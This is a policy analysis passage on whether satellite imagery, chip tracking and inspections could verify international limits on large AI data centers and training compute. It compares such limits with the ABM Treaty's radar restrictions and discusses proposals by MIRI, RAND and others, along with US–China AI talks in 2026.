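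In images taken before the roof is built, the foundations may show how many rows of equipment the owner plans to install. But the layout doesn't identify the chips, and the owner may leave some of the space empty at first.

### Who uses the chips, and for what?

A site's owner can change what the chips are used for without changing the building. Chips can train a new model one week and answer users' questions the next, and several customers can use different parts of a site at the same time. TechNode (2026) reported in September that the Chinese company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. That information came from people familiar with the project and could not have come from a photograph of the site.

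A data center can change users with little visible change in satellite images. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which had been serving a rival AI company. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* includes an image from June 15 in which the data center looks much as it did in February, apart from some new solar panels nearby. Outsiders knew about the change of user because the companies announced it.

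Outsiders often have to guess about data centers in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia whose operator says it handles work related to AI training. Epoch AI first listed the operator as the owner of the chips. In October 2026, it changed the listing to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and marked it as speculative.

The evidence from China is improving but still incomplete. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues estimated that China had about 15 percent of the computing performance in their dataset and the United States had 75 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the real shares could be different. Epoch AI has since tracked Chinese sites building by building, and it includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States. But fewer regulatory documents are available in some countries, and Chinese substations are harder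 to identify because they are often inside buildings.

At Horinger, Epoch AI combined satellite images with a local government notice about a completed building. To estimate the number of chips, it assumed that about 76 percent of the rack space was in use, the reported rate for the surrounding development area. Even if that assumption is wrong by a quarter, the site is far smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, although it has about 18 percent as much power.

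### Could a data center stay hidden?

Analysts disagree about how well satellites can find a data center that nobody has announced. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it may not be feasible to find even the largest sites without knowing where to look, because their buildings can resemble warehouses. Epoch AI has sometimes found sites when it knew the general area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts found the site by looking for buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. While searching for a Meta data center in Ohio, they found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

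These searches worked because the companies used familiar designs and did not disguise the buildings. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. An owner who wanted secrecy could accept a less compact design, or put the chips in a factory that already had a large electricity supply.

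Splitting the chips among smaller sites would make them harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings and lack distinctive features. A 50-megawatt site with the same chips as Abilene would still have roughly 15 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Abilene will have more than 250 times the computing power of that supercomputer, and the 50-megawatt site would have about a sixteenth of Abilene's.

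To match Abilene, an owner would need 16 or 17 such sites, each with electricity, cooling and a share of roughly 400,000 advanced chips. The sites would also need fast connections to train one model together. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to train models across several sites more often anyway, because supplying enough electricity to a single site is becoming hard.

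## Would a limit on large data centers work as the radar limits did?

A limit on large data centers would rest on the same idea as the ABM Treaty's radar limits, that a dangerous capability requires a big installation that other countries can find. Two papers consider how governments might check such a limit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system for finding out how companies and governments have used their AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks for lessons in the history of nuclear inspections.

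Baker discusses the ABM Treaty only briefly. He thinks its ambiguous radar disputes are less useful for judging how well verification works than the record of later treaties with inspections. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already listed the treaty among its references.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, has published a draft US–China agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also cites the treaty, as a precedent for banning interference with satellites. Like Baker, it uses the treaty as an example of how countries check compliance, not of how to choose which component to limit.

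Scher and colleagues' draft contains exact limits, which makes it useful for comparison. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and allow clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents only in declared, monitored facilities. They call these numbers best guesses that need further study.

### Does the most advanced AI require large data centers?

Companies train frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, on very large numbers of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, reported that the largest projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. More efficient methods, such as those behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, had not reversed the trend toward larger projects. A company that learns to train more efficiently can use the same chips to train a better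 model, so it still has reason to build large sites.

But the computing needed to reach any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops to a third every year. If a model takes C₀ operations to train today, an equally capable one will take

C(t) = C₀/3ᵗ

operations after t years. Chips also improve. With the yearly gain of 1.34 in performance per watt that Pilz and colleagues found, the electricity needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about four a year (3 × 1.34).

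The table shows what a 90-day run would need in later years to train a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the table assumes the run achieves half of that. The power figures start from Abilene's 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

| Years from now | Operations | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 260,000 | 210 MW |
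| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 87,000 | 52 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 13 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 3.2 MW |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 0.2 MW |

The power needed for the run in the table would fall to about 50 megawatts, the lower limit of the Federation of American Scientists' satellite study, after one year and far below that after two. By contrast, the power and antenna area a radar needs for a given search depend mostly on physics, so a limit of three million watt-square meters allowed about the same search capability in 2002 as in 1972.

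The yearly factor of three is an average, and progress may be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. Progress could also slow under an agreement, since testing new methods often takes a lot of computing.

These trends suggest that a limit would delay the spread of an ability but not prevent it. A group with 1/k of the computing power behind today's best model could match that model after ln k/ln 3 years, if it kept up with new methods. With 1 percent of the computing power, it would need about 4.2 years. Baker and colleagues also think it is probably impossible to block an ability indefinitely, and that governments should therefore use the delay to understand new models and prepare defenses before others can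 build such models.

Existing models are another problem for a limit on data centers. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues counted such models as near the frontier in 2025. They also estimated that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Because DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies publish their weights, anyone might be able to download a comparable model roughly that soon.

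Shavit pointed out that people can copy a trained model without being detected and run it on consumer chips. The MIRI draft accepts that governments cannot recall published models, but it bans training them further with more than 10²³ operations. The ABM Treaty did not have this problem, because nobody could copy a finished radar.

Large data centers are therefore necessary mainly for building a model more capable than any that exists. A limit on them would do more to slow developers attempting this than to stop others from catching up later.

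### How long would a breakout take?

Data centers take much less time to build than large radars, and a country planning to break out of an AI agreement might not need to build anything. In 1972 neither side had a nationwide network of ABM radars, but the United States and China already have large data centers. Either could start a forbidden training run on chips it now uses for other work.

The lead time would then be the length of the run. A cluster of N chips, each performing r operations per second at full speed and achieving a fraction u of that speed, completes C operations in

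t = C/(N·r·u)

The table gives this time for four clusters at half of full speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft) | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 1,019,000 (Abilene) | 33 minutes | 23 days |

These are minimum times, because they assume that the owner can spread the run perfectly over the whole cluster. Nobody could train a useful model in 33 minutes, since training adjusts the model in many steps that must happen one after another. But the table shows that we can learn little about compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ operations from the existence of a large data center. Abilene could reach the limit in well under a day and spend the rest of the year on permitted work.

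Exceeding that limit would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 chips about eight months, which would give other governments some time to notice and respond.

Nuclear inspectors visit more often when lead times are short. Baker explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon a country could turn it into a weapon. By the same rule, inspectors would have to visit a site with 1,000 chips more often than every 23 days to catch a run of 10²⁴ operations in progress. At the largest sites, only continuous monitoring would be fast enough.

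Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments gave up their existing chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. By contrast, the United States insisted that the Soviets tear down the main buildings of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

This suggests that limiting chip production would work better than limiting data centers. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, where TSMC is the leading manufacturer. A country that could not buy new chips or make its own would have only the chips it already owned, however many data centers it built. But a limit on production would not affect chips already installed.

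### Can a limit be both low enough to matter and visible from outside?

Scher and colleagues expect verification to be fairly straightforward for large data centers, partly because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. But their threshold of 16 H100s is far too low for satellites to verify. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, the threshold corresponds to only about 13 kilowatts, and the smallest site in the Federation of American Scientists' study would use almost 4,000 times as much.

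Choosing a limit was easier for the treaty's drafters because the radars they most wanted to stop were also the easiest to see. An AI threshold low enough to stay effective if training methods improve covers equipment small enough to hide in a closet.

Baker and colleagues prefer a higher threshold. They would watch for the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months, and they suggest it may be practical to monitor only projects with hundreds of thousands. At half speed, 3,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, 12 times the limit in the MIRI draft. A higher threshold intrudes less on ordinary businesses and researchers, but it will stop covering dangerous models sooner if training keeps getting more efficient.

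Both proposals need a fair way to compare different chips. A chip can perform more operations per second if it uses shorter, less precise numbers, so a simple count of operations can mislead. The MIRI draft multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers in bits:

989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 15,824 trillion

An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the product of speed and length is almost the same. Like the treaty's power-aperture product, this figure leaves out some features that affect performance, such as how fast the chip can read its memory.

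A radar's signals reveal its power-aperture product, but a data center does not broadcast the number of operations it performs, so inspectors would have to estimate how many its chips could have performed and compare that with the owner's records. At half of full speed, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would be 0.8 percent of that, so inspectors might miss it if their estimate could be off by 1 percent. Baker and colleagues expect this difficulty with measurements such as power use, which is one reason they focus on large projects.

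Governments would also have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. The ABM Treaty's radar limit could stay fixed for 30 years, but if the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a threshold left unchanged for two years would be nine times too high. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could keep an outdated limit in force.

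Even a correct count of operations would not show whether a model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No similar test can reveal a harmful AI system before it causes harm. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use the number of operations instead, which people can define and count.

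### Could many small sites replace a large one?

A company can train one model on chips in different places, but the chips have to keep exchanging their results. For a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes 64 seconds over a connection of 25 gigabits per second, the MIRI draft's threshold for counting separate machines as one cluster. If training required 100,000 such exchanges, the transfers alone would take 74 days. Connections inside a data center are much faster, so a large site has an advantage.

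That advantage depends on the training method and could shrink. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agreement might have to prohibit research on decentralized training because such research would endanger verification. The ABM Treaty's Agreed Statement D similarly blocked substitutes for radars, but those were at least physical objects, while a better training method may exist only as code.

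The number of sites needed depends on the size of the run. Eight clusters of 16 H100s each could perform 10²⁴ operations in about six months, if the distance between them didn't slow them down. At 2025 prices their chips would cost about $4 million, which almost any government could afford. The MIRI draft therefore treats chips that share work as one cluster wherever they are, though inspectors would still have to detect the sharing. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than 16,000 such clusters, about $8 billion, and a great deal of communication between the clusters. Splitting up chips is therefore a serious threat to a low threshold, but much less of a threat to one set at the frontier.

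Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run. OpenAI's o-series models, introduced in 2024, use more computing power to work through each question, and Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that limits on training may not be enough. An entirely different kind of AI might need far fewer chips, and they concede that the agreement they propose would then fail.

For these reasons, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes restricting research as well as computing. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check compliance. This is a much weaker basis for an agreement than watching radars, because researchers can develop an idea in an ordinary office and the paper leaves open which research to prohibit.

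Substitutes for large radars took decades, money and factories to develop, but some substitutes for a large data center could arrive in a single year and cost little to copy.

### Why the location of a data center does not limit its use

A warning radar on the border is poorly placed to defend the interior, but a data center there can perform the same calculations as one inland, and it has no orientation that a treaty could restrict.

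The Krasnoyarsk radar's location and direction were clues to its purpose, but a photograph of a data center has no similar clues. Shavit wrote that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that at most the code and data differ. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it would be hard to distinguish harmless from dangerous AI work.

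Rules on location could still help in other ways. The MIRI draft would gather large clusters into a limited number of declared facilities. Inspectors might, for instance, need to be able to reach each one within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Scher and colleagues also want the chips kept together so that another country could disable them more easily if their owner broke the agreement. The radars around Moscow were similarly exposed because they were confined to six small circles.

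NIPP, an American defense-policy institute, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to AI, a general-purpose technology (NIPP 2026). The institute argues that countries compete over industrial inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent, and that China would benefit from slowing its rivals while it catches up.

The objection is right that a limit on data centers would also restrict businesses, hospitals and scientists, whereas the limit on large radars had little effect on civilian life. But governments might still be able to count chips, which are among the inputs NIPP lists. Whether China would gain depends on the terms, since an agreement it could secretly evade would help it much more than one inspectors could check.

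### What inspections and chip records would add

Because satellites cannot show what a data center computes, the proposals add ways to look inside. Shavit suggested three in 2023:

- Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory.
- The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check that it would have produced the saved weights.
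- Governments would track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of a country's chips, and the record on any of those chips would expose it, inspectors who check n chips at random will miss the run with a probability of

(1 − f)ⁿ

Inspectors would need about 230 checks to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run that used 1 percent of a country's chips, whether the country had 100,000 chips or ten million. A 90 percent chance of detection is the IAEA's standard for its most sensitive material. If the run used only 0.01 percent of the chips, inspectors would need about 23,000 checks. The calculation fails if the owner has kept some chips off the list, so tracking the chips matters as much as inspecting them.

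Nuclear history supports this concern. Baker found that no country is known to have diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built secret facilities while under those safeguards, and the IAEA did not notice. It later gained broader powers to investigate undeclared sites, though it still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find them. AI inspectors would probably depend on intelligence agencies too.

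Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: whether owners report their large uses of chips truthfully, whether those uses follow the rules, whether known sites are doing unreported work, and whether there are hidden sites. A cheater will try to get past whichever check is weakest. Satellite images can help mainly to find hidden sites, and the RAND paper treats them as a supplement, whereas satellites were the main method of verification under the ABM Treaty.

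The paper proposes six largely independent ways to make these checks. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that monitor data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Governments could start using these last three fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government determined to keep its staff quiet. Most of the technology still needs development, and a capable government could probably defeat current versions.

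Secrecy is another obstacle. Soviet negotiators rejected inspections in 1972 because they feared spying. Inspecting an AI data center could expose more than the building's layout, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model. One possible answer is "confidential computing", in which a chip runs an agreed test on encrypted data and reveals only the result. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes a draft by a researcher named Cankaya with the similar aim of letting adversaries check what runs inside each other's data centers.

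The table compares the treaty's rules with those in the MIRI draft.

| | ABM Treaty | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Most phased arrays up to three million watt-square meters | Unmonitored clusters up to 16 H100-equivalents; training runs up to 10²⁴ operations |
| Location | Warning radars at the border; ABM radars in small areas | Larger clusters in declared facilities open to inspectors |
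| Checking | Satellites and other national technical means | The same, plus inspectors and a register of chips updated at least every 90 days |
| Use | No testing of other equipment in an ABM mode | Only approved training methods in runs above 10²² operations |

The draft goes much further than the treaty in checking how facilities are used. Every training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before it started. But the draft shares one of the treaty's weaknesses. A council of the United States and China could approve special inspections of suspected sites only by consensus. As worded, this would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, much as Starodubov could refuse to halt work at Krasnoyarsk.

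Inspections might not cost much. Baker's rough calculation in 2023 put their direct costs at or below those of nuclear inspections, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. The estimate covers inspectors and interruptions at the sites, but not the far larger cost of leaving chips unused or giving up profitable research.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another study of such methods, assumes that governments strongly want an agreement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws on the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 to argue that how much certainty governments demand is also a political question. The numbers the two sides argued over in those talks reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not the findings of seismologists. They settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required the most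 intrusive checks. An AI agreement might similarly cover large data centers and leave out smaller clusters and research.

### Where US–China talks stood in late 2026

The two governments were discussing AI by then, but not limits on computing. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

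In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing methods would not let either country check the other's models, but they would need some common methods before they could agree on tests.

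The incident channel might also lead to better reporting. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Declarations of chips and training runs would require similar rules, though companies would have to disclose far more.

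Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might be close to the most the current relationship could support. He said the United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Each government still thought in 2026 that it might win the race in AI, whereas in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to fear an expensive race in missile defenses that might not work.

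Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before the two countries let them check long-range ones. He recommended starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried. The dialogue and the incident channel could be a first step toward such a system, but neither gives either country the right to inspect a data center or count its chips.
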